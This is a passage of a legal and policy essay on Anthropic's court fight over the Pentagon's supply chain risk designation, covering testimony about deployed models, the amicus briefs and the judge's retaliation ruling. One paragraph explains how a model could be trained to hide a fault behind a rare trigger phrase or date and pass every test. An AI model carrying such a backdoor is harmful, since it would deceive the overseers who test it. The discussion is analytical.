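The approval role was the most serious of these complaints. Michael said in a later declaration that he was referring to a meeting on 4 December, where he said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a red line. No commander would want to depend on a software company answering the phone during an attack. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told the court that the company had never tried to direct government missions and never would, and Anthropic said it had offered contract language that disclaimed any such authority. Still, a company that can grant or refuse exceptions has some say over operations whenever the military needs one, even if the company does not want that role. The Pentagon could deal with that problem by refusing to sign the contract.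 An open request for a phone call is also weak evidence that Anthropic was planning secret sabotage.

The government's case is strongest when these two halves are combined. If testing cannot fully reveal what is inside a model, the buyer has to rely partly on the seller's good faith. Anthropic, unlike an ordinary software supplier, had said publicly that it could not in good conscience support certain lawful military uses. Michael could worry about what its engineers might do if they learned that the Pentagon was using Claude in one of those ways, even if he did not believe the company was already sabotaging anything.

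Michael made a different argument on CNBC that month, saying that Claude would "pollute" the supply chain because it had a "different policy preference" built into it, as quoted in The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain*. He pointed to Claude's "constitution", the document in which Anthropic sets out the values it trains the model to follow, and said that soldiers could end up with "ineffective weapons, ineffective body armor, ineffective protection". A model trained to be cautious about weapons might give an engineer worse help without anyone at Anthropic intending harm. This possibility is a good reason to test Claude on weapons work and to buy another model if it does badly. But Michael's argument concerns values that Anthropic publishes, whereas the memo was about hidden tampering.

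### What a supplier can do to a model on a classified network

Anthropic first saw the memo on 17 March and answered it three days later. Its main technical witness was Thiyagu Ramasamy, the head of its public sector business. He told the court that Michael had misunderstood how the company delivers Claude to the military.

Anthropic trains a model and hands over a finished copy. For classified work, that copy runs on cloud systems operated by outside defense contractors. Ramasamy described these systems as "air-gapped", meaning they have no connection to outside networks. Anthropic would need access to these systems to turn the model off or rewrite its guardrails during an operation, but Ramasamy said the company had "no ability to access, alter, or shut down the deployed model." Anthropic later told the appeals court in Washington that it had no "kill switch" and could not see how the Pentagon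 used a deployed model, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

Michael's fear makes more sense for the commercial version of Claude, whose safeguards can sometimes interrupt a customer's use. Section 3252 concerns national security systems, and Ramasamy's evidence was that Anthropic could not intervene there. Someone who knew Claude mainly as a commercial product could easily assume that the company could also intervene on military networks.

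The worry about drift also depended on a misunderstanding. A deployed model does not keep learning from the people who use it. It computes each reply from fixed weights and the text it is given. Claude can answer the same question differently on two occasions because it selects words partly at random from a range of likely ones, but this variation is there from the first day. A fixed model can also become less useful as its knowledge goes out of date. Neither effect gives Anthropic a way to tamper with the model. Ramasamy said that Claude does not "change or degrade on its own", and that Anthropic could not alter it alone once it was running inside a secure government system. New training data could reach the Pentagon only in a new model.

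A new model must go through the Pentagon before it replaces the old one. According to Ramasamy, the Pentagon tested Anthropic's updates extensively before deploying them in June and November 2025. Testers can give the new version the kinds of task the military needs, compare its answers with the old version's, and look for refusals or strange behavior. Anthropic cannot force a sudden replacement, because the Pentagon can keep its current version if testers dislike the results, though it cannot do so forever without missing out on improvements.

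Of the dangers in the Michael Memo, the one that holds up best is that a model could already contain a hidden fault when it is delivered. Tests might miss the fault because they cover only a sample of the situations in which a model will be used. A saboteur could train a model to behave normally until a rare phrase or a certain date triggers the fault, and the model might then pass every test. Ramasamy's evidence shows that Anthropic could not reach a model after delivery, but it does not rule out sabotage before then.

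But this danger is much narrower than the one the government's lawyers described. Anthropic would have to plant the fault months ahead, without knowing which operation it might affect, and then could not see whether the military had crossed a red line. Any company that trains a model for the Pentagon, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, could attempt the same attack, as could a spy or a disgruntled employee at any of them. The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, according to the August judgment of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The case against Anthropic in particular then depended on whether its conduct gave the Pentagon reason to expect sabotage.

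### What the Pentagon left unanswered

Lin gave the government until the morning of 24 March to rebut Ramasamy. Michael filed another declaration explaining what he had meant by an approval role. He did not dispute that Anthropic lacked access to deployed models, or that Claude stays the same until someone replaces it. The government had only four days to answer technical evidence, but the questions were about the Pentagon's own networks, and the Pentagon had labeled the company a risk three weeks earlier.

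The original paperwork had other gaps. Michael had not explained why he thought Anthropic had privileged access to Claude after delivery. The two officials who recommended the designation had not said why Anthropic's updates were more dangerous than those of other software companies. All of them had concluded or accepted that milder measures would not work, but none had named a measure that the Pentagon had considered. The government also gave the court a background report on Anthropic that a contractor had prepared on 26 February, the day before Hegseth's announcement. Lin found that this report did not corroborate the risks either.

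The evidence of hostility was thin too. Anthropic's Sarah Heck had told the court that the talks "remained cordial and amicable" through 27 February, and Michael did not contradict her. He did complain about Anthropic's behavior in the press, but both sides had been making their case there.

### The hearing on 24 March

Lin sent the lawyers some of her questions before the hearing. In one, she asked what evidence showed that Anthropic could still reach or control Claude once the government had it, according to All Rise News' *Judge seems to doubt Pentagon's attempt to 'cripple' Anthropic is legal*. She opened the 90-minute session by setting aside whether Claude was safe enough for autonomous weapons or surveillance. She called that "a fascinating public policy debate" but said Hegseth had the right to decide what the Pentagon bought. She was troubled that the three measures did not seem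 tailored to the national security concern, and said, "It looks like an attempt to cripple Anthropic."

She then turned to the sentence in Hegseth's post that barred every military contractor from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Eric Hamilton, the Justice Department lawyer, agreed that the sentence had "absolutely no legal effect at all". He said he knew of no statute that would let Hegseth issue such a ban. He said people should read the sentence with the one before it, which announced the coming designation, and that only the designation had legal force.

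Lin called this "pretty surprising" and asked whether the sentence was false. Hamilton agreed that it did not reflect what the Pentagon immediately intended to do. When Lin asked why Hegseth had written it, Hamilton answered, "I don't know." Law & Crime's *'I find that pretty surprising'* (2026) records the exchange.

Hamilton also described a much narrower ban than the one contractors had read about. The Pentagon would not end a company's contract because it used Claude for other customers. The designation would not even stop a contractor from using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, under a general license to write software for a national security system. This clarification helped contractors, but it was hard to reconcile with the Michael Memo, because if the Pentagon seriously expected Anthropic to hide malicious functions in its products, code written by Claude would be an obvious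 place to look for them.

Michael Mongan, who argued for Anthropic, welcomed the concessions but said they had come 25 days late. According to S&P Global, he told Lin that more than 13 million people had read the post by then and that an employee at a military contractor would take it literally. The government also refused to accept a court order blocking the sentence it had just called meaningless. When Lin asked what would prevent the Pentagon from changing its mind, Hamilton said the department was still assessing the situation and would act as needed to reduce the risk from Anthropic.

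Hamilton defended the designation by arguing that Anthropic had "revealed itself to be an untrustworthy and unreliable partner" and that the court owed the administration "substantial deference" on security risks, according to Liedtke and O'Brien in *Judge questions Pentagon's motives for labeling Anthropic as a security threat*. Courts usually defer to the government on such questions because judges lack its access to intelligence and its military experience. Hamilton said that Anthropic had damaged trust by questioning how the military used its technology, and that it might manipulate a future update to interfere with operations. Lin did not see why a supplier's questions would make anyone suspect it of planning to "build in a kill switch".

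In response to her written question about access, Hamilton did not dispute Mongan's statement that Anthropic could not alter Claude once it was on government systems. He also acknowledged that he knew of no Pentagon information suggesting that the company could update or modify its products there without consent. He said the Pentagon was carrying out an audit to find out whether any such risk existed. An audit was a sensible response to Michael's worries, but Hegseth had declared three weeks earlier that the risk was established and that no measure milder than exclusion would be enough.

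Hamilton also conceded that Hegseth's letters to Congress lacked the discussion of less intrusive measures that Section 3252 requires. Mongan said that Hegseth had made his decision on 27 February and left officials "scrambling around after the fact" to fill in the paperwork. He asked Lin to put things back as they had been that morning, before either post. She gave him until the end of the day to submit evidence of which agencies named in the suit used Claude, and gave the government another 24 hours to respond.

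## The companies, researchers and theologians who backed Anthropic

Anthropic had a good deal of outside support before the hearing, filed as amicus briefs, which are written arguments from people who are not parties to a case but want to inform the court. Lin (2026), in *Order re Amicus Curiae Briefs*, accepted the first five briefs on 12 March and let anyone else file without asking permission. She gave Anthropic's supporters until the next afternoon to file and the government's supporters until 17 March.

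No outside party seems to have filed a brief supporting the government. Law360's list of documents in the case includes briefs from eight groups, none of them for the government. The list is incomplete (it omits Microsoft's brief, for instance), but Lin's March order cites no brief for the government either. The lack of such briefs is a poor measure of opinion, since anyone who agreed with the Pentagon could leave the argument to the Justice Department.

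### Microsoft and the other contractors

The day after Anthropic sued, Microsoft filed in support. It sells cloud computing and AI to the Pentagon and builds Claude into some of its products, so the designation affected its own contracts. Microsoft (2026) asked Lin for a temporary restraining order that would suspend the Section 3252 designation for existing contracts. It argued only that a pause would serve the public interest and left the constitutional claims to Anthropic.

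Microsoft's best point was that the Pentagon had six months to stop using Claude, while its contractors had to comply at once. Microsoft would have to search its Pentagon products for any that used Claude, rebuild them, and confirm that the new versions still met the contracts. Where nothing could replace Claude, it might have to ask for a waiver. Microsoft warned that all this could "hamper U.S. warfighters at a critical point in time". It also noted that the government had publicly issued only one earlier order of this kind, under a related law, against a foreign company, Acronis AG.

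Microsoft wrote that American AI should not conduct domestic mass surveillance or "start a war without human control". Its position on surveillance matches Anthropic's, but its position on weapons is much weaker, because it does not rule out machines that choose and kill their own targets in a war that humans began, as Anthropic's red line does. Microsoft added that it believed the government respected its position, and it pointed to OpenAI's new contract as a sign that Anthropic and the government could still make a deal. It supported Anthropic's motion mainly as a way to get both sides talking again.

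Technology associations also filed a brief. TechNet (2026) announced it on 16 March with the Computer & Communications Industry Association, the Information Technology Industry Council and the Software & Information Industry Association. It described the groups as representing the entire technology sector. That overstates the support, since an association's brief does not commit every member to each argument. But an association does let a company object to a large customer's actions without using its own name.

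The March order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California lists some of the practical questions trade associations raised. Their members did not know whether the Pentagon would reject a product already on the market because Claude had written some of its code, or whether they could keep hosting Claude, alongside dozens of other models, for commercial customers with no connection to defense.

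ACT, an advocacy group for small developers, raised similar worries with the court. Its members asked whether they could still use Claude Code, and what to do about open-source libraries, the free code that many programs share. These libraries might contain code Claude wrote, and developers often couldn't tell. Hamilton's concession about Claude Code at the hearing settled part of this, but by then ACT's members had waited almost four weeks, and small firms are less able than Microsoft to pay lawyers to estimate what is allowed.

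A group of "values-led investors", who choose investments partly by a company's principles, argued that the government's measures would discourage companies from speaking publicly about their principles.

### Employees of rival companies

The first brief from inside the AI industry arrived within hours of the lawsuit. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic* reported 37 signers, who were engineers, researchers, scientists and other professionals at Google and OpenAI. The best known was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. They signed in a personal capacity, so the brief did not commit either company.

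The signers called the designation "an improper and arbitrary use of power", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Google workers back Anthropic's US challenge to risk designation* (2026). They thought it would hurt American competitiveness and make people in the field less willing to discuss the dangers of AI openly. They also defended the red lines themselves, which Microsoft had only partly done. Newswav's *OpenAI and Google workers back Anthropic in legal battle with US government* quotes their view that the best current systems "cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting", and that nobody should make such systems available for mass surveillance of Americans.

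This is useful support for Anthropic's technical case because it came from people who build competing models and whose employers stood to gain if Anthropic lost its government business. But 37 volunteers from two companies cannot show what the whole field thinks. They wrote that scientists widely recognized the concerns as "requiring some kind of response", which leaves open whether that should be a contract term, a new law or a more reliable model.

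Many more employees, nearly 900 across Google and OpenAI, signed an open letter, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). They urged their own leaders to refuse government requests to use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous lethal targeting, which are essentially Anthropic's red lines. The brief had instead addressed the government's treatment of a competitor.

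Google's staff had won a similar argument in 2018, when their objections helped persuade the company not to renew its work on Project Maven, a military program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Nolan notes that Amazon and Microsoft then took over the work. Employees who change what their own company does may therefore not change what the military gets.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less friendly to Anthropic than some of his staff. After Amodei accused him in a leaked memo of giving Trump "dictator-style praise", Altman said it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. Nolan read this as an indirect attack on Anthropic. Altman's remark is close to Michael's argument that unelected executives should not set military policy, but it did not address whether Anthropic belonged on a list of supply chain risks. OpenAI, Google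 and xAI do not appear as amici in Law360's list or in Lin's March order. All three had their own Pentagon agreements, which gave them a reason to stay out of court whatever they thought of the designation.

### The theologians' argument

Groups of fourteen Catholic scholars filed briefs in San Francisco on 13 March and in Washington three days later. Crux's *Prominent Catholic thinkers pen brief for embattled AI giant Anthropic* (2026) lists Michael Griffin among the California signers. Thomas Berg replaced him in Washington, and the other thirteen signed both. Charles Camosy, Joseph Vukov, Brian Patrick Green and Brian Boyd wrote the argument. In the Washington brief, the Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026) stress that they do not speak for the Church, that they have no general partiality to Anthropic, and that many of them differ with the company on where AI development should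 go.

The scholars cite popes, bishops and the Catechism (the Church's official summary of its teaching), but no court decisions. They start from the principle that a use of a tool can be technically possible and legal and still be wrong. Amodei's statement that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept "all lawful uses" makes the same moral point, because agreeing to the clause would mean relying on the law alone to judge whether the military's uses of Claude were moral. The scholars argue that it is reasonable to draw clear limits around a technology that can violate life, dignity and freedom, and that Anthropic's limits show "caution, not defiance". They do not claim that a company has a legal right of conscience.

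They also argue that the principles Anthropic trains into Claude are an extra safeguard, most valuable on classified systems and in other places where people cannot supervise a model closely. Michael thought these principles would "pollute" the supply chain.

The scholars' argument about surveillance starts with human dignity. In Catholic teaching, a person's dignity is tied to their relationships, and private communication exists for the good of those relationships. A government that collects private communications for some other purpose therefore treats people as objects and their relationships as "mere sources of data". The scholars also cite the Catechism, which says nobody has to reveal the truth to someone who has no right to know it. They accept that privacy is not absolute, so their argument would presumably allow some surveillance of particular suspects, but they think mass surveillance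 by the Pentagon would clearly go too far.

Their other objection comes from subsidiarity, a principle they trace to Pope Pius XI's 1931 encyclical *Quadragesimo Anno*. It holds that the smallest and most local body able to do a job should do it, because the people closest to a problem understand it best. Mass surveillance moves the power to watch and judge people to a distant central authority. An AI system there might flag someone without any information about their daily life, and leave them caught in a "kafkaesque bureaucracy". Local police and state governments would also lose some discretion, although they would have to live with the results. The scholars also fear that central surveillance could be a step toward totalitarianism.

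Subsidiarity adds to the usual privacy argument by explaining why the size and distance of the body conducting the surveillance matter. The principle would be a weaker objection to a city that ran the same system on its own residents, and the scholars would need to rely on dignity in that case.

The scholars' argument about weapons is stricter than Anthropic's. It relies on *jus in bello*, the part of just war theory that governs conduct during war. This part of the theory requires any use of force to be proportionate to a legitimate military goal and to respect the immunity of noncombatants. The scholars hold that violence is justified only if a human judges both points in the particular case. They call these judgments "prudential", meaning that they require practical wisdom, and deny that pattern matching can replace them. In their view, no autonomous weapon could meet the conditions of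 a just war, because such weapons lack this judgment by definition.

The scholars treat this reason as authoritative, and cite the Vatican's opposition to autonomous weapons since 2013 and its recent call for a global moratorium. They also argue, without relying on Catholic teaching, that autonomous weapons make it harder to say who is responsible for a death, and that they speed up military decisions, perhaps until no human can take part.

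A defender of these weapons could reply that a commander makes the required judgment when deciding where and when to release the weapon. The scholars' insistence on a *particular* judgment suggests that they would find this too general, since a crowd may gather after the launch, but they do not address this reply. Their argument also has less force against Golden Dome, Michael's favorite example, because an interceptor that hits a warhead in space kills no one there. But they also quote the US bishops, who take the stronger position that human control is essential over "any weapon system".

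The scholars agree with Anthropic that current AI is too unreliable for autonomous targeting. They draw a comparison with Waymo, the self-driving car company, which expects its cars to be at least ten times safer than human drivers. They argue that Waymo accepts risks from unpredictable roads but not from a malfunctioning machine. Although the scholars defend Anthropic's refusal, they would reject lethal autonomous weapons "even if shown to be perfectly reliable". Amodei had offered to help make such weapons more reliable.

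### Free speech and civil liberties groups

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) led a coalition that included the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the libertarian Cato Institute, the tech industry coalition Chamber of Progress and the First Amendment Lawyers Association. The coalition filed a brief in March supporting emergency relief and another in June. The June filing, *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026), calls the Pentagon's conduct a "temper tantrum" and argues that it violated the First Amendment in two ways.

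FIRE and its partners argue that the government retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, an argument that Anthropic also made and Lin accepted. Their more ambitious argument is that the decisions people at Anthropic make about what Claude will say, analyze or refuse are the company's own expression, as is the usage policy that reinforces them. On this view, the Pentagon was trying to make Anthropic change its message when it demanded that the company remove its limits. The coalition relies partly on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court warned against letting the government change private speech to suit its own ideas.

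This argument fits some of the facts better than others. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act might have forced Anthropic to retrain Claude, which closely resembles making someone rewrite their own work. But most of the dispute concerned a contract clause that had no technical effect on the model. A buyer may also ask for software that behaves in a certain way, and it would be strange if every such request raised a First Amendment problem. The coalition's objection to the penalty for refusing is stronger. Lin relied on Anthropic's public and private statements about its limits, and did not need to decide whether Claude's design is speech.

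The coalition sometimes overstated its case. It wrote that the Pentagon "admits" to retaliation, although the government's lawyers denied throughout that the government was punishing speech. The Cato Institute's *Anthropic v. Department of War* describes the designation as forbidding any federal contractor from working with Anthropic "in any capacity". Hegseth's post was narrower, covering only companies that did business with the military, and the designation itself was narrower still.

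The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology also asked to file in the Washington case, in support of preliminary relief (*Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union*, 2026). As the ACLU explained when it announced the brief, they made the retaliation argument and also warned against forcing AI companies to provide their tools for mass domestic surveillance. That warning brings them closer to endorsing one of Anthropic's red lines than an argument about speech alone would require.

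Others who filed in Washington focused more on the limits of government power. In an April brief, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026) argued that the government had violated the First Amendment, threatened the free market and ignored the plain meaning of the statute, according to a summary by its law firm, BCLP. The foundation also argued that the government's actions would deny Anthropic the scale it needed to compete with foreign rivals. Chambers' *Norton Law Files Amicus Brief in DC Circuit* reports that another group of amici, including Freedom Economy, argued that Hegseth had exceeded his authority by punishing Anthropic well beyond defense contracting.

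### Former officials, a union and human rights groups

Newser's *Anthropic Has a Powerful Friend in Pentagon Fight* (2026) reported that retired military leaders also took Anthropic's side. Lin quoted military leaders' warning that the government's measures "will materially detract from military readiness and operational safety." The warning matters because Hegseth had justified the measures on the grounds of American troops' safety. Retired officers usually lack access to the Pentagon's current intelligence, but the government had pointed to no secret evidence against Anthropic. Law360 lists one brief from former secretaries and others, and another from former senior national security officials.

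The same list includes human rights and technology justice organizations, and the American Federation of Government Employees, the federal workers' union. The union had its own retaliation dispute with Trump over an executive order. The federal appeals court that covers California had found that hostile remarks in the talking points accompanying the order did not prove retaliation, because the government would have issued the order anyway. The government could hope for a similar result against Anthropic, and Lin had to explain why the cases differed.

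These groups, which included a union, a libertarian institute and a software company, could agree that the government should not penalize a supplier this way over a disagreement. That point was fairly narrow, and agreeing on it did not require a common view of autonomous weapons. The breadth of the coalition is good evidence that the penalties alarmed people well outside Anthropic's usual circle, including some with money at stake. Only some of the amici argued that Anthropic's red lines were in the right place, so the coalition's breadth is poor evidence for that claim.

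### How Lin used the briefs

Lin drew most on the amici who described harm to themselves or to the public. In the March order, she cited the AI employees and the investors to support Anthropic's claim that the measures would frighten people out of speaking. Their support was useful but hardly decisive, because the government did not dispute the point. She also cited the small developers and the trade associations on the confusion the measures had caused.

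The briefs carried more weight when the judge considered the public interest, because they described harm to people who had no part in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. She wrote that amici had "credibly described significant harms", and relied on the military leaders' warning about readiness, the employees' fears for professional debate, and the costs that sudden changes in government rules impose on small developers.

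Lin did not cite the theologians. She quoted the AI employees on open discussion and the potential for "catastrophic misuse", but not on whether Claude was reliable enough to choose targets. She had left that question to the Pentagon, so the moral and technical arguments for the red lines played little part in her decision. She also quoted a brief, which she did not identify, that called the government's measures "attempted corporate murder". Lin answered that they "might not be murder", but that the evidence showed they would cripple Anthropic.

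Several groups filed again in June, when Anthropic asked for a final judgment. They included FIRE's coalition, the AI employees (now 38 of them), and the small developers, for whom the Association for Competitive Technology filed *Amicus Brief of ACT in Support of Summary Judgment* (2026). The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation, which had previously filed in Washington, also filed in California. Industry Trade Associations (2026) filed through Crowell & Moring, the law firm that had written Microsoft's brief in March.

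By then the trade associations were reporting "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray", as quoted in the August judgment of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Some members had to rebuild products to keep their Pentagon contracts. They also feared that the government could treat them as it had treated Anthropic, without first making any findings or giving them a chance to respond.

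## Why the judge found likely retaliation for speech

Lin addressed the First Amendment claim first. She accepted that the Pentagon may hold its own view of AI in warfare, argue for it, and choose suppliers who agree. But officials may not use government power to punish people for disagreeing with them. The Supreme Court had applied that rule in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), a case about a New York regulator accused of pressuring insurers to drop the NRA. If officials had banned Anthropic only because it refused a contract term, they might have broken other laws, but they would not have retaliated against speech.

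### The three-part test

In the March order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Lin used the test for retaliation that binds federal judges in California. The plaintiff must show that:

1. it engaged in activity that the Constitution protects;
2. the government's actions would "chill a person of ordinary firmness" from continuing that activity;
3. the protected activity was a substantial motivating factor in what the government did.

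Lin pointed to Anthropic's public statements as protected activity, including Amodei's January essay and his refusal on 26 February. Courts give their strongest protection to speech on matters of public concern. She cited *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), in which the Supreme Court protected people who had picketed near a soldier's funeral, a harder case than an essay about autonomous weapons.

The government did not dispute that its measures would chill an ordinary speaker, so Anthropic's decision to keep talking and go to court made no difference. Over a hundred business customers had contacted the company with fears and doubts about being associated with it. Law firms were telling clients who sold to the government to audit their use of Claude, and some customers had already ended their contracts. A company that saw this happen to a competitor would probably keep its next disagreement with the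 Pentagon private.

### What the officials wrote

Lin thought these officials had more or less put an unlawful motive in writing. Officials seldom do, which is why motive is often the hardest part of a retaliation claim to prove. In his post, Hegseth accused Anthropic and Amodei of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'", a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. He called their stand "a cowardly act of corporate virtue-signaling" and an example of "Silicon Valley ideology". Trump called Anthropic's people "Leftwing nut jobs".

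Both men also accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the military, which Lin took to mean public pressure. The government had not disputed that the private talks were cordial, or that Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so the pressure the men complained of was presumably in the press.

That is a fair inference, but the posts can also be read as complaints about the contract. Trump's sentence goes on to accuse Anthropic of trying to force the Pentagon "to obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Hegseth likewise insisted on "full, unrestricted access" to the models for every lawful purpose. Anthropic supplied the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems, so its refusal put pressure on the military regardless of how politely Amodei phrased it.

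The Michael Memo is harder for the government to explain, because Michael was supposed to give security reasons. He wrote that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat" with the Pentagon, and he cited its chief executive's public statements as a reason for distrust. He also complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin called these passages "direct evidence" of motive.

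She also wrote that Michael had raised the company's risk level "principally" because of its publicity. That word is probably too strong, since he also listed the contract terms, the supposed approval role and the question about the Venezuela raid. But Anthropic had to show only that its speech was a substantial factor. The government might have answered that officials can treat speech as evidence of danger, as they surely could if a supplier announced a plan to sabotage a weapon. But Amodei had announced no such plan. He had said openly which work Anthropic would not do, and a saboteur would have little reason to give that warning.

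### Is refusing a contract term speech?

Lin found that Anthropic had probably met all three requirements. The burden then shifts to the government, which must show that it would have taken the same action even without a wish to retaliate. Showing that officials *could* have taken it for a legitimate reason is not enough. The rule makes sense because people often act from mixed motives, and an official's resentment of the speaker causes no harm if the official would have done the same thing without it.

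The first of the government's two replies was that it had not reacted to speech. According to RTÉ's *Trump administration defends Anthropic blacklisting in US court*, the Justice Department argued in its brief that Anthropic's refusal to drop its restrictions "is conduct, not protected speech", and that "no one has purported to restrict Anthropic's expressive activity."

Michael Dorf, a law professor at Cornell, had raised a similar doubt in the week Anthropic sued. In Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026), he imagined a company that sells the National Park Service traps for catching wolves and coyotes alive, on condition that the service only relocates the animals. The service then demands the right to use the traps for any lawful purpose. The company suspects that the service wants to kill the animals to benefit ranchers, so it refuses, and the government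 penalizes it. Dorf agreed that this would be retaliation, but he thought it would be for refusing to take part in something the company considers wrong, and that such a refusal is not speech even when it is based on principle. He noted that Hobby Lobby, a company with religious objections to covering some contraceptives for its employees, had relied chiefly on a religious freedom statute.

Lin did not decide whether private bargaining is protected. She separated Anthropic's refusal from its public explanation of the impasse and treated the explanation as speech. Dorf had written that Anthropic could still win if officials had wanted to punish it for its other speech, and he regarded the remarks about "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "virtue-signaling" as close to an admission that they did. He and Lin therefore largely agree on the law. It is harder to establish whether officials were punishing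 the refusal or the speech, since Anthropic refused and spoke out at nearly the same time.

Dorf also suggested that his analogy might fail because Claude, unlike a trap, is "in a sense built out of expression". In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples against her beliefs. Doğa Özden, then a law student at Cornell, applied that case to the training of AI models in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make* (2026). Özden argued that Anthropic's staff express values when they write Claude's constitution, and again when they decide during training whether the model refuses too much or too little. On this view, forcing them to train a model with other values would make them express those values.

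Özden thought this was a safer basis than the argument in the brief from FIRE's coalition, which he read as protecting only what a model produces. Under that argument, the Pentagon could perhaps have forced Anthropic to retrain Claude and hand over the weights, since Anthropic would no longer be running the model.

Like the coalition's argument, Özden's fits the threat to use the Defense Production Act better than the three measures, since Anthropic could have signed the clause without changing the model. His argument would also have consequences well beyond this case. Özden accepted that a law against *training* civilian robots to kill people would have to pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. Lawmakers could avoid that test by forbidding the robots to kill and leaving the method to the manufacturer. Lin could rule for Anthropic without deciding any of these questions.

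### The wrong counterfactual

In their second reply, on causation, the government's lawyers argued that if Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's term, "the challenged actions would not have occurred." Lin answered that this was "the wrong question to ask."

The government's statement may well be true, but it shows only that the refusal was one cause of the measures. Anthropic's public speech may also have been necessary. To rule that out, the government had to show that Trump and Hegseth would have done the same things if Amodei had turned down the clause in a private letter and nobody at Anthropic had said a word in public.

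Lin asked the right question, but her answer is more open to argument. She reasoned that Anthropic's red lines had been in place since the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, and that nobody had called the company untrustworthy until it made the dispute public. But the Pentagon's position had also changed. It began asking for "all lawful uses" in the fall of 2025, and in January 2026 Hegseth made the clause compulsory for every AI contract, which put Anthropic's limits in conflict with Pentagon policy.

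The ultimatum of 24 February is the government's best evidence. Hegseth's threat at that meeting was very close to what happened on the Friday. He tied it to the contract, and there is no sign that he asked Amodei to stop talking to the press. He also made it two days before Amodei's public refusal, the most prominent speech in the case. One could read the directives as the government doing what it had said it would do.

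Lin did not address this in her free speech analysis. But the timing helps the government less than it seems to, because Amodei's essay, his interview with the New York Times and weeks of news stories all came before both the ultimatum and the directives.

She put more weight on how far the government had gone. If this had been only a contract dispute, she wrote, the Pentagon "would presumably have just stopped using Claude", which would also have dealt with the fear that Anthropic might interfere in operations. Instead, Trump's ban reached even the National Endowment for the Arts, which could no longer use Claude to design its website. Calvert (2026), in *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, made the same point: Trump and Hegseth could have simply ended the contract, and their posts had worked against them, at least at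 this preliminary stage.

Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, a column on the legal site Lawfare, thought it "patently obvious" that the government had retaliated for protected expression. The government fairly obviously wanted to punish Anthropic, but the severity of the measures is weaker evidence of why. The Pentagon was pressing OpenAI, Google and xAI to accept the same clause, so it had a reason to make refusal look damaging even if Anthropic had refused in silence. That would have been an ugly way to negotiate, but closer to the treatment of Dorf's trap maker than to retaliation for speech.

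The government had to prove that it would have treated Anthropic the same way if the company had stayed silent. That will be hard, because the memo it produced to explain the designation gave Anthropic's behavior in the press as one reason the company had become a greater threat. Lin had good grounds on this record to find that Anthropic would probably win, but she went further than the evidence supports in saying that the measures "leave little question" about motive.

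The government later corrected its question, arguing that if Anthropic had refused without any public statement, the Pentagon "still would have assessed the same risk", according to the August judgment of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Lin rejected this version too, partly because the record didn't mention a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. The argument is also incomplete, because the Pentagon could have assessed the same risk and responded much more mildly.

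### The federal unions' case

Lin had to deal with a recent decision in the government's favor from the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court whose rulings bind her. *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2026) concerned an executive order that removed collective bargaining rights at many agencies on national security grounds. Six unions that represent about 800,000 federal employees said that Trump was punishing them for suing and criticizing his administration. A district judge blocked the order, but the Ninth Circuit lifted the block on 26 February, the day before the directives. The judges amended the decision in June without changing the result.

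The judges applied the same test Lin used. They assumed that the unions could meet its three requirements and decided the case on causation. Congress had allowed the president to exclude an agency from the bargaining law if its primary functions include national security work and the law does not fit its security needs. Trump's order followed the statute's wording and expressed no hostility. The White House made the hostile remarks in a fact sheet, where it complained that certain unions had "declared war on President Trump's agenda". But it also gave a security reason there, saying that union agreements made it harder to remove poor performers from agencies with security missions. The judges concluded that Trump would have issued the order for that reason in any event.

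Lin distinguished the case in a footnote. She wrote that the unions had relied on stray remarks accompanying a neutral order, whereas the measures against Anthropic were retaliatory on their face. She added that the government had given no legitimate security reason for such sweeping prohibitions.

Lin's point about the wording is plainly right for the two directives but less clearly right for the designation, because the statutory findings in Hegseth's formal letter are worded neutrally. To find hostility, she had to go beyond the letter to the Michael Memo, much as the unions had gone beyond the executive order to the fact sheet. The memo is better evidence than the fact sheet because it was part of the recommendation on which Hegseth acted, while the White House wrote the fact sheet to explain the order to the public.

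Her argument from the breadth of the measures is harder to reconcile with the appeals court's approach. The unions, too, had argued that the order covered agencies with no meaningful role in national security, and that it exempted some police officers and guards but no one at the Bureau of Prisons, whose staff the lead union represents. In the amended opinion, the judges declined to infer "the most jaundiced, retaliatory account" from this pattern. The government could ask for an equally generous reading of the decision to include the National Endowment for the Arts. The best answer is that a statute let Trump choose which agencies to exclude from bargaining, whereas neither he nor Hegseth cited any statute on 27 February.

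Judge John Owens agreed with his colleagues but cautioned that a ruling on a preliminary injunction may give little guidance about how a case should end. The full record may look quite different from the early one, he wrote, and whether the government would have acted anyway is purely a question of fact. His caution limits what the government can conclude from the unions' defeat, and likewise what Anthropic could conclude from Lin's March order.

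### Deference, and what Lin left open

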